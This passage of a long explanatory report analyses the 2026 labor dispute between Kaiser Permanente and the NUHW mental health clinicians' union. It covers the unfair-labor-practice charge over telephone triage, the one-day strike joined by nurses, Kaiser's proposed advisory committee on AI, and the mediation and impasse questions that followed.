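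If the Board upheld the charge and agreed that triage had helped cause the strike, all ten would be entitled to their old jobs as soon as they offered to return. Kaiser would owe them back pay for any further delay, even if it had honestly thought the strike was economic. The Board would also normally order Kaiser to restore therapists' triage work if the union asked, and to bargain before changing it again. Kaiser could argue that rebuilding the old system would be too burdensome, an argument that would get stronger with time. The Act does not allow the Board to fine Kaiser for this kind of violation.

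Such a result could take years. In the ten doctors' case, their union filed its first charge in January 2024, the regional director issued a complaint in December 2025, and the judge ruled in 2026. The employers could still appeal to the Board and then to a court.

If the Board's staff dismissed the charge, the strike would count as economic unless some other violation had contributed to it. Kaiser could keep the replacements, and the ten strikers would have to wait for suitable vacancies. Kaiser still could not fire the other strikers for taking part. NUHW could appeal to the Board's General Counsel in Washington, normally within two weeks. The NLRB's letter in another case from early 2026 allows a union more time if it gives a good reason. A dismissal would not necessarily mean that Kaiser had bargained properly, because the staff could also dismiss a charge that was filed late.

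If the Board deferred the charge, the ten would not know whether their walkout was a ULP strike, because the arbitrator would decide only whether Kaiser had broken the contract. If Kaiser won and the Board accepted the award, the charge would probably end and the strike would look economic. If NUHW won, the arbitrator might return some triage work to therapists, and the Board might then close the charge without ruling on it. To get a ruling on the strike, the ten would probably need a separate charge over Kaiser's refusal to take them back.

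NUHW could also withdraw the charge, as unions often do when they settle a contract. The clinicians ratified theirs in November 2026. If NUHW withdrew the charge, the Board would never decide whether the March strike was an unfair labor practice strike.

Whether the walkout legally counted as an unfair labor practice strike or an economic strike probably made little difference to the actual strikers, whose only certain loss was a day's pay. NUHW had announced that the walkout would end at 6 a.m. the next day. To replace a striker permanently, Kaiser would have had to hire a licensed clinician for the job before the striker came back. An employer facing a one-day strike normally uses managers and temporary staff or postpones appointments. Kaiser also had more than 100 vacancies for licensed clinicians in the region the previous October, so it had little reason to give a new recruit a striker's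 job. Even if the strike was economic, a replaced therapist would have had a claim to any vacancy that was substantially the same as the old job.

### Why NUHW called it a ULP strike

In its strike announcement, NUHW said that members would strike "in response to Kaiser deploying new technology to replace their work" and that the strike was "predicated on" the charge. It did not say that it chose this basis to protect the strikers' jobs, but that is a safe inference because unions know the rule on replacements well. UNAC/UHCP's *FAQ* (2026), written for a ULP strike at Kaiser that January, told members that retaliation for taking part in a protected strike is illegal.

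The legal protection may have helped NUHW persuade people to strike on 18 March, even if nobody was likely to lose a job. The charge allowed the union to tell therapists that the law protected them from permanent replacement, a stronger assurance than saying the risk was small in practice. However, that protection depended on winning the case.

A ULP strike may also make it easier to strike again. Workers who repeatedly walk out for short periods as part of one plan can lose the Act's protection, because the Board regards this as neither working nor striking. Short strikes over separate violations carry less of that risk. NUHW never said it had considered this, and it held only one strike in this dispute, but a union planning a one-day walkout in the middle of long negotiations would have wanted to keep the option of another.

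The other likely reason is public opinion. Pay was unsettled, and the union had made its own wage proposal, but KTVU reported that the union said the dispute was not about pay. Patients have more reason to care who answers the phone when they call in distress than whether therapists get a raise of 17.5 or 20 percent. The charge centred the strike on the change in who answers those calls, which the state was already investigating.

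Employers often object that unions use the ULP label tactically, to get legal protection for strikes that are really over the contract. There is some evidence for this at Kaiser. UNAC/UHCP based the strike it began in January 2026 on claims of bad-faith bargaining, but Bloomberg Government's *Kaiser Health Staff Strike Over Unfair Labor Practice Claims* (2026) reports that the union meant to stay out until it got a fair contract. *Kaiser Bargaining Updates* (2026), from UFCW Local 324, a union of pharmacy and laboratory workers, credits a "powerful three-day unfair labor practice strike" with helping to win raises of 21.5 percent. In a leaflet for a planned strike at Kaiser, NUHW (2019) similarly praised its previous ULP strike as a show of strength and listed staffing, benefits and wages among its reasons for the next one.

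The timing in 2026 also fits the objection. Kaiser had opened the telephone line more than two years before the strike, but the contract talks were stalled in the month the clinicians walked out. If triage alone had been intolerable, they might have walked out sooner.

NUHW has a good explanation for the delay. The clinicians had a contract until 30 September 2025, and striking before then could have broken any no-strike promise in it. The Supreme Court held in *Mastro Plastics* (1956) that a general no-strike promise does not prevent strikes against serious unfair labor practices, but it is hard to say whether the Board would have considered the triage change serious enough. The union had also been complaining publicly about triage in Northern California for eight months before the strike, and its members had been reporting mistakes for longer, so it did not invent the grievance to give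 the strike a legal basis.

A union also cannot secure the protection just by calling a walkout an unfair labor practice strike. If the Board finds no violation, the workers who relied on the union's assurance bear the loss. That loss was likely to be small in a one-day strike, so NUHW could rely on a charge with a doubtful filing date at little risk. The risk would have been much greater in an open-ended strike like the one in 2022, because Kaiser would have had weeks to recruit replacements.

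## The one-day strike of 18 March 2026

NUHW asked its members to authorise a one-day strike. Voting ran from late January to 21 February 2026. The union announced that 92 percent had voted in favour but did not say how many had voted. A San Francisco Chronicle report, excerpted in KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning*, described the 92 percent as a share of "participating members".

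Kaiser presented its third package at a bargaining session on 27 February. On 4 March it told its clinicians that it had received notice of a strike from 6 a.m. on Wednesday, 18 March to 6 a.m. the next day. Another session on 12 March produced no new proposals. On 16 March Kaiser wrote to the clinicians about their "personal decision about whether to strike" and asked them to confirm that they would come to work.

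According to NUHW's *Kaiser mental health strike to start at 6am Wednesday March 18* (2026), the union planned picket lines outside five Kaiser medical centres, starting at 6 a.m. in Oakland and Sacramento and at 8 a.m. in Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa. All five would end at 2 p.m. Late in the morning the Oakland pickets marched down Broadway to Kaiser's headquarters for a noon rally. Bechtel, who was there, put the marchers in the hundreds, including nurses and outside supporters, and NUHW estimated "several hundred". The speakers included Nikki Fortunato Bas, an Alameda County supervisor. Sophia Mendoza, NUHW's president, said "We will be like flies to them!" and promised that members would hand out leaflets at the Oakland Marathon and other events where Kaiser had a presence.

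### Turnout and missed appointments

Neither side published a turnout figure. Most news reports gave the number of people the unions represent, 2,400 clinicians and 23,000 nurses, not the number who stayed away from work. KQED more carefully wrote "up to 2,400" clinicians.

Kaiser probably had a fair idea of the turnout, since it had asked clinicians whether they were coming in. During a longer strike by other employees that winter, it said in a statement carried by the Fullerton Observer's *Kaiser Permanente Statement About the Open-ended Strike* (2026) that more than 40 percent of its nurses and pharmacists were back at work across the striking locations, and up to 58 percent in some areas. It gave no such figure when it wrote to the clinicians on 2 April about their own strike. A low turnout would have helped Kaiser's case, so the omission is weak evidence that most of them struck. But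 Kaiser also had less reason to publish a figure after a one-day strike, because no one was left on strike to persuade back to work.

Kaiser said its facilities were open on the day of the strike. Before the strike, it had warned that it might postpone some appointments, without saying how many, and would contact the affected patients to reschedule, according to *Kaiser Permanente One-Day Strike Expected to Affect Northern California Locations*, a notice from LACERA, the pension fund for Los Angeles County employees.

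Under the expired contract, a full-time therapist had about six hours a day with patients. If all 2,400 clinicians had worked that schedule and joined the strike, they would have missed about 14,400 hours of appointments. The real number was certainly lower, because some work part time and others do jobs with fewer booked appointments. NUHW cites a state finding that Kaiser cancelled 11,803 therapy appointments during the ten-week strike in 2022. The daily average from that strike would not be a good estimate for 18 March, since many appointments never get booked during a long strike.

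### The nurses and engineers who joined

More than 23,000 registered nurses in the California Nurses Association (CNA) called a strike for the same 24 hours, as did the engineers of Local 39, who run and maintain Kaiser's buildings. The nurses outnumbered the mental health clinicians by nearly ten to one, so they could disrupt Kaiser much more.

Both groups were holding a sympathy strike, which is a strike in support of other workers' dispute. Unlike the clinicians, whose contract had expired, both groups had contracts in force and had to consider whether those contracts allowed them to walk out. The nurses had ratified theirs, a four-year agreement, in a vote that ended on 2 December 2022, according to National Nurses United, the CNA's national union.

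Federal law generally protects a worker who joins a sympathy strike, but a union can give up that right in a no-strike clause. If the clause covers sympathy strikes, the employer can discipline people who take part and seek damages from the union. Many clauses ban strikes in general terms without mentioning sympathy strikes. NUHW's *Statewide Strike Questions and Answers*, written to encourage members of another union to join a strike at Kaiser, relies on a 2002 federal appeals court ruling about Children's Hospital, in a case to which the CNA was a party. The court held that a waiver of the right to sympathy strikes must be "clear and unmistakable", and that a general no-strike clause is not enough without proof that both sides meant it to cover them. The NLRB has been less favourable to unions. In *Indianapolis Power & Light* (1985), it presumed that a broad ban covers sympathy strikes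 unless the contract or other evidence shows otherwise.

Kaiser and the CNA had already fought over this question. In September 2011, three weeks into a new contract, CNA nurses held a 24-hour sympathy strike for NUHW. Courthouse News quotes the contract as saying "There shall be no strikes, lockouts, or other stoppages or interruptions of work". Kaiser sued, alleging a breach, and asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration. The CNA answered that the contract did not prohibit sympathy strikes.

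Sympathy strikes have nevertheless become fairly common at Kaiser. When NUHW called a five-day strike for December 2018, the CNA and Local 39 both gave notice of sympathy strikes. Kaiser said it was disappointed because it had agreed "generous contracts" with both unions earlier that year (Kaiser Permanente's *Notices received for NUHW strike, CNA and Local 39 sympathy strikes*). KQED reported that in 2021 mental health workers were among the Kaiser employees who walked out for a day to support the engineers, who had been on strike for two months. In 2026, the engineers supported the mental health workers in turn. This history may help the unions legally, because the court and the Board look at past practice when deciding what a general clause was meant to cover.

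A short sympathy strike carries less risk than a long one. In *Buffalo Forge* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a federal court may not stop a sympathy strike while an arbitrator decides whether the contract forbids it. A 24-hour strike ends long before the arbitrator rules, although the employer can still seek damages. There is no sign that Kaiser did so in 2026.

The public learned of the nurses' plan about two days ahead, but Kaiser must have known earlier, because the ten-day notice rule for health care strikes required the CNA to notify the company by about 8 March.

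The nurses had their own reasons to join. Dolores Trujillo, a Roseville nurse and CNA board member, said in National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18* that nurses would not stay silent while executives pushed "untested and potentially unsafe or ineffective A.I." on patients. Katy Roemer, also a nurse, told Insurance Journal she wanted AI that was transparent and let people do their jobs. The nurses' contract was also in its last year. By September 2026 they were picketing during their own negotiations, according to Kaiser Permanente's *We continue normal operations as CNA conducts picketing* (2026).

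ZNetwork's *Kaiser Permanente, AI and the Workers on Strike Again*, a left-wing commentary sympathetic to NUHW, treats the nurses' support as the most important part of the day. It argues that Kaiser's workforce had been deeply divided since 2009, when the Service Employees International Union took over its California health care local, whose ousted leaders then founded NUHW. But the sympathy strikes of 2011, 2018 and 2021 suggest that the nurses, engineers and therapists had been cooperating for years.

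### Kaiser's other strikes that winter

The clinicians' strike followed other strikes at Kaiser that winter. On 26 January, around the time the clinicians began voting, 31,000 nurses and other health professionals in UNAC/UHCP started an open-ended strike in California and Hawaii. More than 3,000 pharmacy and laboratory workers in Southern California held a coordinated three-day strike, which ended on 12 February, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *31,000 Kaiser workers end strike, mental health clinicians back walkout*.

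The larger strike ended at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, 24 February, the day after NUHW announced its vote. UNAC/UHCP's *Largest open-ended health care strike in U.S. history ends at Kaiser Permanente* (2026) presents the return to work as the clearest way to a final agreement, so the union did not yet have one. The union also cancelled its picket lines for 23 February. Wells (2026), in *Operating engineers at healthcare giant Kaiser Permanente to join 31,000*, reported that more than 500 engineers in Southern California planned to begin their own open-ended strike that same day. By 18 March, UNAC/UHCP members were voting on tentative agreements that their union said included protections on staffing and AI.

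Some left-wing critics thought NUHW should have struck alongside the 31,000. WSWS, the socialist news site, wrote that the union had "forced their members to remain on the job without a contract". It argued that one-day protests with campaign-style rallies demoralise workers who want a real fight, and that a united, indefinite strike could have shut down Kaiser in Northern California. The Spartacist League, a small Trotskyist group, had made a similar case on 5 February. Its *Kaiser Hospital Strike* (2026) blames the disappointing end of the Southern California therapists' strike in 2025 partly on co-workers who crossed their picket lines.

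NUHW does not appear to have answered this criticism publicly. The critics are right that it had a choice, because the clinicians' contract had run out in September and they could have voted in the autumn and been ready to strike by January. A joint strike became impossible once the vote was set to close on 21 February, because with ten days' notice the clinicians could not have walked out before 3 March.

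But a joint strike probably would not have shut Kaiser down in the north, because most of the 31,000 worked elsewhere. The workers who could have closed the northern hospitals, the CNA nurses and the Local 39 engineers, were under contract. An indefinite sympathy strike would have put them at much greater legal risk than a one-day strike and given Kaiser time to get a ruling against them. The Spartacist League recognised the problem and wanted Kaiser's unions to get rid of their no-strike clauses, but it is hard to see how they could have done so by February. NUHW's members also knew how hard long strikes were, after ten weeks out in the north in 2022 and more than six months in the south. ZNetwork's commentary was more favourable to the one-day strike, calling it a "practice" strike and probably a taste of what was to come.

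Wells also criticised the wider use of unfair labor practice strikes, arguing that workers who strike under that label cannot legally raise economic demands. In fact, such a strike can also have economic aims.

### A strike "over AI"

Many of the headlines were about AI. The San Francisco Chronicle's was "Kaiser Nurses Join Northern California Strike Over AI", as quoted in KFF Health News' *Thousands Of Kaiser Nurses Join Strike Over Use Of AI*. KQED's headline mentioned both AI and patient care. NPR's headline was about AI replacing human providers, but the programme's host, Mary Louise Kelly, introduced Chatterjee's report by calling Kaiser's future use of AI "one of the reasons" for the strike. The Guardian's headline, reproduced in Information for Practice's *‘Thank God they’re still alive’* (2026), was instead about therapists' claims that the new screening system put patients at risk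 by delaying their care.

The strikers also talked about AI, but usually alongside other concerns. Leemore Federman, the San Leandro therapist, told KQED that Kaiser wanted to remove the workload limits that gave therapists enough time for existing patients. She feared layoffs and more referrals to outside contractors. Harimandir Khalsa, the triage clinician from Walnut Creek, described self-harming patients whom telephone staff had sent to outside providers. A therapist who spoke to WSWS anonymously said two of her biggest reasons for striking were the threat of replacement and Kaiser's attempt to undo what the last strike had won.

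NUHW itself had begun to emphasize AI before the strike. When it announced the vote in February, it put AI last in a list of three things Kaiser wanted from the contract. By 4 March, it had moved AI into the subheading of its strike announcement and discussed it before the other contract issues. After the strike, NUHW told members with evident satisfaction that coverage by NPR, the Associated Press and The Guardian had focused on AI algorithms replacing therapists' work. NUHW had also become more careful in how it described triage. In its February and early March announcements, it said telephone operators and AI decided the next step for "most patients". On the eve of the strike, it changed this to "many patients" and explained that some spoke to an operator while others filled in a questionnaire.

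The Guardian obtained an internal survey from 2025 in which more than a third of Kaiser's mental health workers in Northern California said the company had already introduced AI or other technology that they feared could harm their work or their patients' care. Almost half were uncomfortable using AI tools in their clinical practice. Adam Horwitz, who studies digital technology in mental health care at the University of Michigan, told KQED that health companies often decide to adopt AI in high-level meetings with little input from workers, which makes workers suspicious.

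Kaiser denied that AI made care decisions or was replacing therapists, and said it had spent nearly $2 billion since 2020 on mental health facilities, staff and its provider network. But in April, Kaiser confirmed to NPR that it was evaluating tools from Limbic, a British company that makes AI assistants for patient intake and support. It said it might use them "to assist members in accessing care" but was not using them yet, according to Michigan Public. Helping patients get access to care is close to what triage clinicians do, so the strikers had good reason to worry about the next few years, even if Kaiser's description of its current practice was accurate. Khalsa wanted clinicians to keep their part in deciding what care a patient needs if Kaiser did use AI, but she did not ask for a ban.

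Kaiser also called the strike "an unnecessary distraction from negotiations" when it reported the notice on 4 March. The two sides lost no scheduled bargaining time to the strike. They had already agreed to meet on 12, 25 and 31 March, and they kept all three dates. Kaiser had a better point if it meant that the argument over AI drew attention away from its three operational proposals, without which it would not sign a contract. But Kaiser contributed to this itself when, two days before the strike, it issued a message that opened with a defence of its position on AI and did not mention the appointment ratio or preparation time.

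## Kaiser's proposal for a joint AI committee

Kaiser made its main offer on AI on 4 June 2026, at the 34th bargaining session, eleven weeks after the strike. It proposed a committee of managers, clinicians and union representatives to advise it on using AI in mental health care. NUHW turned the offer down that day. The union first wanted Kaiser to accept the Southern California wording, under which new technology is meant to assist clinicians, not replace them. The committee would have given clinicians a regular chance to ask about new software, but Kaiser could have ignored its advice.

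### From the strike to the June session

At the sessions of 25 and 31 March, NUHW presented revised proposals on technology and pay. The only change to the technology proposal that it described to members was a new sentence, taken from Kaiser, saying that AI cannot replace mental health clinicians. The revised pay proposal covered raises, bilingual pay and extra steps for long service. In its February comparison, NUHW had asked for raises of 10, 7 and 6 percent over three years, backdated to October 2025, and for bilingual pay to double to $3 an hour. Neither side gave the revised figures in its account of the spring sessions.

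Kaiser rejected both revisions on 24 April. NUHW (2026) told members that Kaiser had otherwise brought back its existing comprehensive proposal with a slight "change in wording". Kaiser then said the union owed it an answer on its three operational proposals, which Kaiser had last modified on 15 October. NUHW replied that Kaiser had "cobbled together" those proposals from existing articles on management rights, workload and layoffs, and that the union had revised its own positions on these subjects several times, most recently on 27 February.

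Kaiser wanted responses to its new documents, while the union was responding article by article, so each side could believe it was waiting for the other. On layoffs, for example, NUHW wanted to keep the ban on job losses caused by contracting out and add three to seven months' severance pay for other layoffs. The union was thereby responding to Kaiser's model-of-care proposal, but under a different heading.

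The next meeting, planned for 30 April, apparently went ahead, judging by Kaiser's count of sessions. Neither side seems to have described it publicly, but it probably went badly, because NUHW filed its charge of bad-faith bargaining the next day. The negotiators did not meet again for five weeks. Kaiser later complained that the union had returned from the break with no new proposals, but on technology and pay, at least, the union had some reason to think it was Kaiser's turn.

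### What the committee could do

Kaiser brought two documents on 4 June. One corrected the years in its wage offer, and the other was titled "Committee on Artificial Intelligence". According to NUHW (2026), Kaiser's chief negotiator called the second "major" movement.

The proposal's text is not public, so outsiders must rely on each side's summary. Kaiser said the committee would consist of its own leaders, mental health clinicians and union representatives, and would give "input and recommendations on the implementation and use of AI". NUHW said the committee would meet for one hour every three months, with "a few token union members", and could advise only on how to introduce technology that Kaiser had already chosen. In a fact sheet dated 1 July, NUHW added that Kaiser could veto the people the union appointed. NUHW did not mention this veto in its June bulletin, which is odd because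 it would have been one of the union's best arguments that the committee lacked power.

The summaries agree that the committee could only make recommendations, but they differ on when it would get involved. Kaiser told clinicians in June that they would have a voice in "exploring new AI technology", and in August it referred to how technologies are "evaluated and implemented". The timing matters because clinicians might persuade Kaiser to choose another product or demand better privacy terms before it buys one, but once it has signed with a supplier, they can probably influence only the training and some of the settings.

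Neither summary mentions a union veto over new tools, a limit on layoffs, or a right to see supplier contracts, test results or error rates. NUHW has a separate legal right to information it needs for bargaining and grievances, but managers had already refused to show the union's bargaining committee proof of the safeguards for Abridge, the note-taking software. A joint committee with four hours of meetings a year and no right to documents would depend heavily on what Kaiser chose to present.

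It is less clear whether the union could have gone to arbitration. If the committee was part of the contract, NUHW could probably have filed a grievance when Kaiser failed to hold a meeting. But an arbitrator could hardly have ordered Kaiser to follow the committee's advice, because the contract allowed Kaiser to ignore it.

The committee's scope may also have been too narrow. Kaiser described it as a committee on AI, but many of the clinicians' complaints were about the E-visit, which is probably a fixed questionnaire rather than AI. Kaiser could have said that the E-visit was outside the committee's scope. The Southern California clause avoids this problem because it covers new technology in general.

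The five model-of-care committees from NUHW's 2022 contract were stronger than the proposed AI committee because Kaiser had to carry out their recommendations. According to the union, Kaiser was now trying to abolish them.

### Why NUHW refused

Kaiser told its clinicians that NUHW had rejected the proposal "outright without engaging on its substance". The union did refuse to negotiate the details, but Kaiser left out the union's reason for refusing and its condition for negotiating them. NUHW wrote that it had told Kaiser it was not against AI and would welcome "a truly collaborative committee". It saw "no point" in discussing the particulars until Kaiser agreed to the southern wording, because its main concern was that AI would replace clinicians.

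This made sense as a bargaining tactic, because once the union began to discuss seats and meeting times, Kaiser could have treated the committee as its answer on AI and pressed NUHW to drop the wording. Kaiser did say that its proposal addressed the union's concerns.

The tactic had a weakness because the southern wording is only a statement of purpose, although the union told members that it "guarantees A.I. won't replace us". The southern contract also relies on an advisory committee, though the union holds half its seats.

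NUHW could have proposed its own version of the committee and added the southern wording to it. It might have asked for equal seats, documents before Kaiser bought anything, and written reasons whenever Kaiser rejected a recommendation. This would have tested how much say Kaiser was willing to give clinicians, and a right to documents might have helped them more than the statement of purpose. NUHW could still have made such a proposal after its refusal, since Kaiser said in August that its offer still stood.

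NUHW also said the proposal's wording "further opens the door" to replacing clinicians, but it did not quote the passage, so the claim cannot be checked without the proposal's text. A clause confirming that Kaiser selects and introduces AI might have this effect by helping the company argue later that the union had given up its right to bargain over those decisions.

### The Alliance agreement

In June Kaiser compared its proposal to committees it had negotiated with the unions in its Labor Management Partnership, a 29-year-old arrangement for running some programmes jointly. NUHW is not part of the partnership. In August Kaiser said it had offered NUHW a "similar framework" to the one it had established "earlier this year" with the Alliance of Health Care Unions.

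That framework was older than Kaiser implied. Negotiators for Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions agreed on *AI and Technology* (2025) on 22 August 2025, four days before Kaiser presented its three operational proposals to NUHW. It took effect only when the Alliance unions ratified their contracts in spring 2026, which may be why Kaiser waited. But Kaiser had a model for a joint committee throughout its dispute with NUHW over technology, and did not offer one until after the strike.

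The main terms of the Alliance agreement are:

- A task force of five union and five management members discusses technology projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. It may agree to review other large projects, can bring in outside experts, and makes recommendations.
- Unit-based teams, in which staff and managers from one department work on improvements, get training in innovation and a better system for sharing ideas. Kaiser has more than 3,500 of these teams.
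- AI should add to clinicians' own judgement, and people should be able to check its work and step in where that makes sense.
- Kaiser must tell the union, following local practice, about new AI that will monitor productivity or performance. Disputes over this rule go through the local contract.
- Discussion at the task force does not replace local notice and bargaining over a project's effects.

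The agreement also refers to an older agreement on employment and income security. According to MIT Sloan, that agreement protects workers from layoffs during restructuring or technological change. The negotiators who wrote the AI terms spent little time on job security, apparently because the older agreement already covered it.

The two offers differed most in job protection. The Alliance unions could accept an advisory task force because they had job protection elsewhere. NUHW's clinicians had a narrower protection, a rule that certain outside referrals would not eliminate their jobs, and Kaiser wanted to remove it. NUHW's fact sheet quotes Kaiser's replacement language as allowing the use of outside providers to "result in the elimination" of therapists' jobs. A similar committee would therefore have left NUHW's members much less secure than the Alliance's.

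The agreement's place in the new contracts also limits what the Alliance unions can enforce. OFNHP (2026), a union of nurses and other health workers in the Pacific Northwest, told members that wages, working conditions and protections against subcontracting would move into local contracts, where the union can file grievances. It listed workers' voice in AI among the programmes that would go into a separate Partnership Addendum. UNITE HERE Local 5 (2026), in Hawaii, described a similar split, in which its local arbitration process settles disputes over the language that moves into its contract. In the AI text, only the rule on monitoring expressly sends disputes to the local contracts.

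Some Alliance unions described the result in stronger terms. UNAC/UHCP's *Bargaining Updates* (2026) lists "Critical AI Protections" and tells members that the union secured language ensuring that AI "does not come at the expense of" skilled professionals. UFCW Local 400 referred to language that would "help shape and safeguard the future of healthcare workers". The shared AI text contains no such guarantee, though local contracts may add to it. Like NUHW with its southern clause, these unions had to persuade their members with a fairly modest text.

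### Who called it a landmark

In its August message, Kaiser said the MIT Sloan School of Management had recognised the Alliance framework as a "landmark agreement". The phrase comes from a July 2026 report by MIT Sloan emeritus professor Thomas Kochan, MIT Sloan professor Erin Kelly, and Arrow Minster of San Francisco State University. The report states that its views are solely those of its authors, so the judgement was theirs and not the school's.

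The researchers knew the negotiations unusually well. Kochan has studied the partnership since it began in 1997. Before bargaining opened, he advised leaders on both sides to form a special group on AI and showed them a plan for involving workers in technology decisions. The researchers then observed that group, having agreed not to advise the negotiators and to let Kaiser and the Alliance read a draft and suggest changes. In an interview published by MIT Sloan, a member of the team said they had "worked with and observed" the parties. Neither Kaiser nor any union is among the funders named in the report, and the researchers disclose all these arrangements. But the agreement they assessed followed some of their own team's advice.

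The sentence Kaiser quoted is from the executive summary, which was edited from a first draft by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but the main text also calls the agreement a landmark. Kaiser did not mention the paper's reservations. MIT Sloan reports that the statement of values "does not establish clear, enforceable guidelines or guardrails" and that the agreement focuses less on protecting employees than some other unions' deals do. One such deal, between the union UNITE HERE and the catering company Aramark at Fenway Park in Boston, combines notice and consultation over automated beer sellers with job protections and compensation for the workers affected.

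The report also shows that early involvement was hard to agree on, even with unions that Kaiser regards as partners. Union negotiators wanted workers to take part from the "inception" of a project, when Kaiser decides what problem the technology should solve. Managers doubted that this was practical, and one warned that "inception" was so hard to define that it would lead to grievances. The unions repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, and managers kept answering that compiling one might not be feasible. Some managers told the researchers privately that they saw little value in some of the existing joint committees.

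Seventeen representatives from each side worked out the Alliance terms in more than 150 hours of discussion, with facilitators and visiting experts. The researchers doubt that ordinary bargaining could have produced these terms. Kaiser gave NUHW a draft at a single session, after almost a year of ordinary bargaining. The two committees had a similar advisory role, but in its summaries Kaiser does not promise NUHW equal seats or anything like the unit-based teams, or say whether local bargaining would continue alongside the committee.

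### A replacement for the E-visit

These differences could matter if, for example, Kaiser wanted to replace the E-visit in Northern California with a chatbot that interviews patients and refers them to care. NUHW might instead have sought a binding clause such as "Kaiser shall not give a patient a mental health referral generated by software until a licensed clinician has reviewed it."

| | Committee offered to NUHW | Alliance terms | Binding clause |
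|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears about the chatbot? | The committee, perhaps only after Kaiser has chosen it | The local union, through notice of its effects, and the task force if the project is within its scope | The union, if the clause also requires notice |
| Who can object? | Committee members, by making a recommendation | Task force members, and the local union in bargaining | The union, by filing a grievance |
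| Who decides? | Kaiser | Kaiser, after any bargaining the law requires | Kaiser chooses the chatbot, but an arbitrator can enforce the review |
| What protects therapists' jobs? | Nothing in either side's summary | The separate job-security agreement | The review work stays with clinicians, but layoffs remain possible |

The task force would discuss this chatbot only if its members agreed to, because Northern California probably counts as a single market. In this case, the Alliance unions would get stronger protection from local bargaining and the job-security agreement, which don't depend on the task force.

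The committee Kaiser offered NUHW could still do some good. If its clinicians noticed that the chatbot, like the E-visit, never asked about suicidal thoughts, they could recommend adding the question. Kaiser would have good reason to agree, since the change would cost little and could prevent a death.

A recommendation that a clinician review every referral would be harder to win. If each review took five minutes, a thousand referrals a week would take about 83 hours, or the weekly patient hours of nearly three full-time therapists. Kaiser could reject this as too expensive, and the committee could only raise it again three months later. Under the binding clause, the union could take the case to an arbitrator, who could order Kaiser to stop sending referrals that no clinician had reviewed.

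The clause would also have a drawback for patients. Someone who filled in the questionnaire on a Saturday night might have to wait until Monday for a referral that the E-visit now gives in seconds. The rule would last for the whole contract, even if good evidence showed the software was safe for mild cases. Kaiser's objection to restrictive language is reasonable here, although an exception for mild cases would address much of it.

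The committee alone would have left intact NUHW's legal right to bargain when the chatbot changed therapists' working conditions. Kaiser's model-of-care proposal probably would have removed that right, at least for the decision to introduce the chatbot. If NUHW had accepted both proposals, its members could have had just an hour every three months to comment on decisions that Kaiser might otherwise have had to negotiate with them.

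## Mediation, the San Francisco hearing and where the talks stand

On 4 June 2026, the day NUHW rejected the AI committee, the two sides agreed to bring in a mediator. Four days of mediation in August produced no progress, by the union's account. Meanwhile, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors held a hearing on Kaiser's proposals, and on 1 September it asked Kaiser to withdraw three of them. By late November the clinicians had ratified a new contract.

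### What a mediator can do

A mediator helps two sides reach an agreement but cannot impose one. In a labour dispute, the mediator often puts the teams in separate rooms and carries offers between them. Suppose Kaiser would accept the Southern California wording on AI if the union gave up the one-to-five appointment ratio. Kaiser might not want to tell the union this directly, because the union could treat the wording as conceded and keep defending the ratio. A mediator can instead ask the union, as a hypothetical, what it would give for the wording. If the two sides' answers don't match, neither has openly made a concession. Some mediators also write their own settlement and ask each side privately for a yes or no.

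This could have helped with one problem in the talks, that Kaiser bargained by package while the union answered article by article. It could do less about the main disagreements, because after 34 sessions both teams understood each other's positions well.

An arbitrator, by contrast, makes a decision that binds both sides. In earlier disputes between Kaiser and NUHW, arbitrators interpreted an existing contract. Arbitrators can also write the terms of a new contract, but in the private sector they normally do so only if both sides agree to arbitration. Even the NLRB cannot write the terms. In *H.K. Porter* (1970), the Supreme Court held that the Board could not make a company accept a contract clause, even though the company had bargained over it in bad faith.

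Kaiser and NUHW settled with a mediator's help in 2022 and again in 2025. Both times the clinicians were on strike, which gave Kaiser an obvious reason to want them back. In August 2026 the northern clinicians were working under their old conditions, so a failed mediation did Kaiser much less harm.

### Whether a "standstill" is an impasse

Kaiser Permanente told its clinicians on 11 June that progress was "at a standstill" and that it hoped mediation would "break the stalemate". It used "standstill" again on 1 July. "Standstill" and "stalemate" are close in meaning to "impasse", the point at which an employer may impose its last offer, though neither word has legal force.

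The Board decides from the facts whether an impasse exists, and the employer has to prove it. Under *Taft Broadcasting* (1967), the Board considers the bargaining history, each side's good faith, the length of the talks, the importance of the disputed issues and what both sides understood about the state of the talks. The word "standstill" could count a little under the last factor, as evidence of what Kaiser believed. NUHW's *San Francisco supervisors show support for Kaiser therapists at special hearing* (2026) calls the situation a "deadlock", which could also count a little under that factor.

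In June, the case that the talks had reached an impasse was weak. Kaiser had just made a new proposal on AI, and both sides had agreed to mediation, which would make little sense if further talks were futile. On 10 August, Kaiser said it was still "optimistic that mediation will help move negotiations forward". The case became stronger after the August sessions failed, because the talks had by then lasted 13 months and Kaiser had not changed its three operational proposals since October.

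If Kaiser had declared an impasse at the end of August, it could have tried to introduce its 5 percent raise, end the appointment ratio and apply its new definition of preparation time without the union's consent. It could not have imposed a no-strike clause, because a union has to agree to give up the right to strike. Its demand for "sole discretion" over models of care would also have been open to legal challenge. In *McClatchy Newspapers* (1996), the Board held that even at a genuine impasse, an employer could not impose a merit-pay plan that left raises entirely to its own discretion, because this would shut the union out of later bargaining over pay. The Board might not have applied that reasoning to the design of a health service, but NUHW would have asked it to.

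Kaiser would also have risked a Board order to restore the old terms and compensate clinicians for any losses. The Board could order this if it later found that there had been no impasse, or that Kaiser's unfair labor practices had helped cause the impasse. NUHW had already accused Kaiser of bad-faith bargaining in its charge of 1 May. If the clinicians struck over an unlawful change, Kaiser could not permanently replace them.

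Kaiser neither declared an impasse nor called its offer final in its June, July and August messages. It ended the June message by asking clinicians to encourage their union leaders to conclude the talks. Kaiser probably meant the word "standstill" more for the clinicians than for the Board.

### The argument over dates

On 1 July Kaiser Permanente accused NUHW's leaders of "stalling". It said that it was ready to start mediation as soon as possible, but that the union had refused to agree to any dates and had said it was not available until August. The two sides later agreed on 11 to 14 August. Kaiser Permanente repeated the complaint the day before mediation began, telling staff it was entering the process in good faith "despite the delays NUHW has put in the path".

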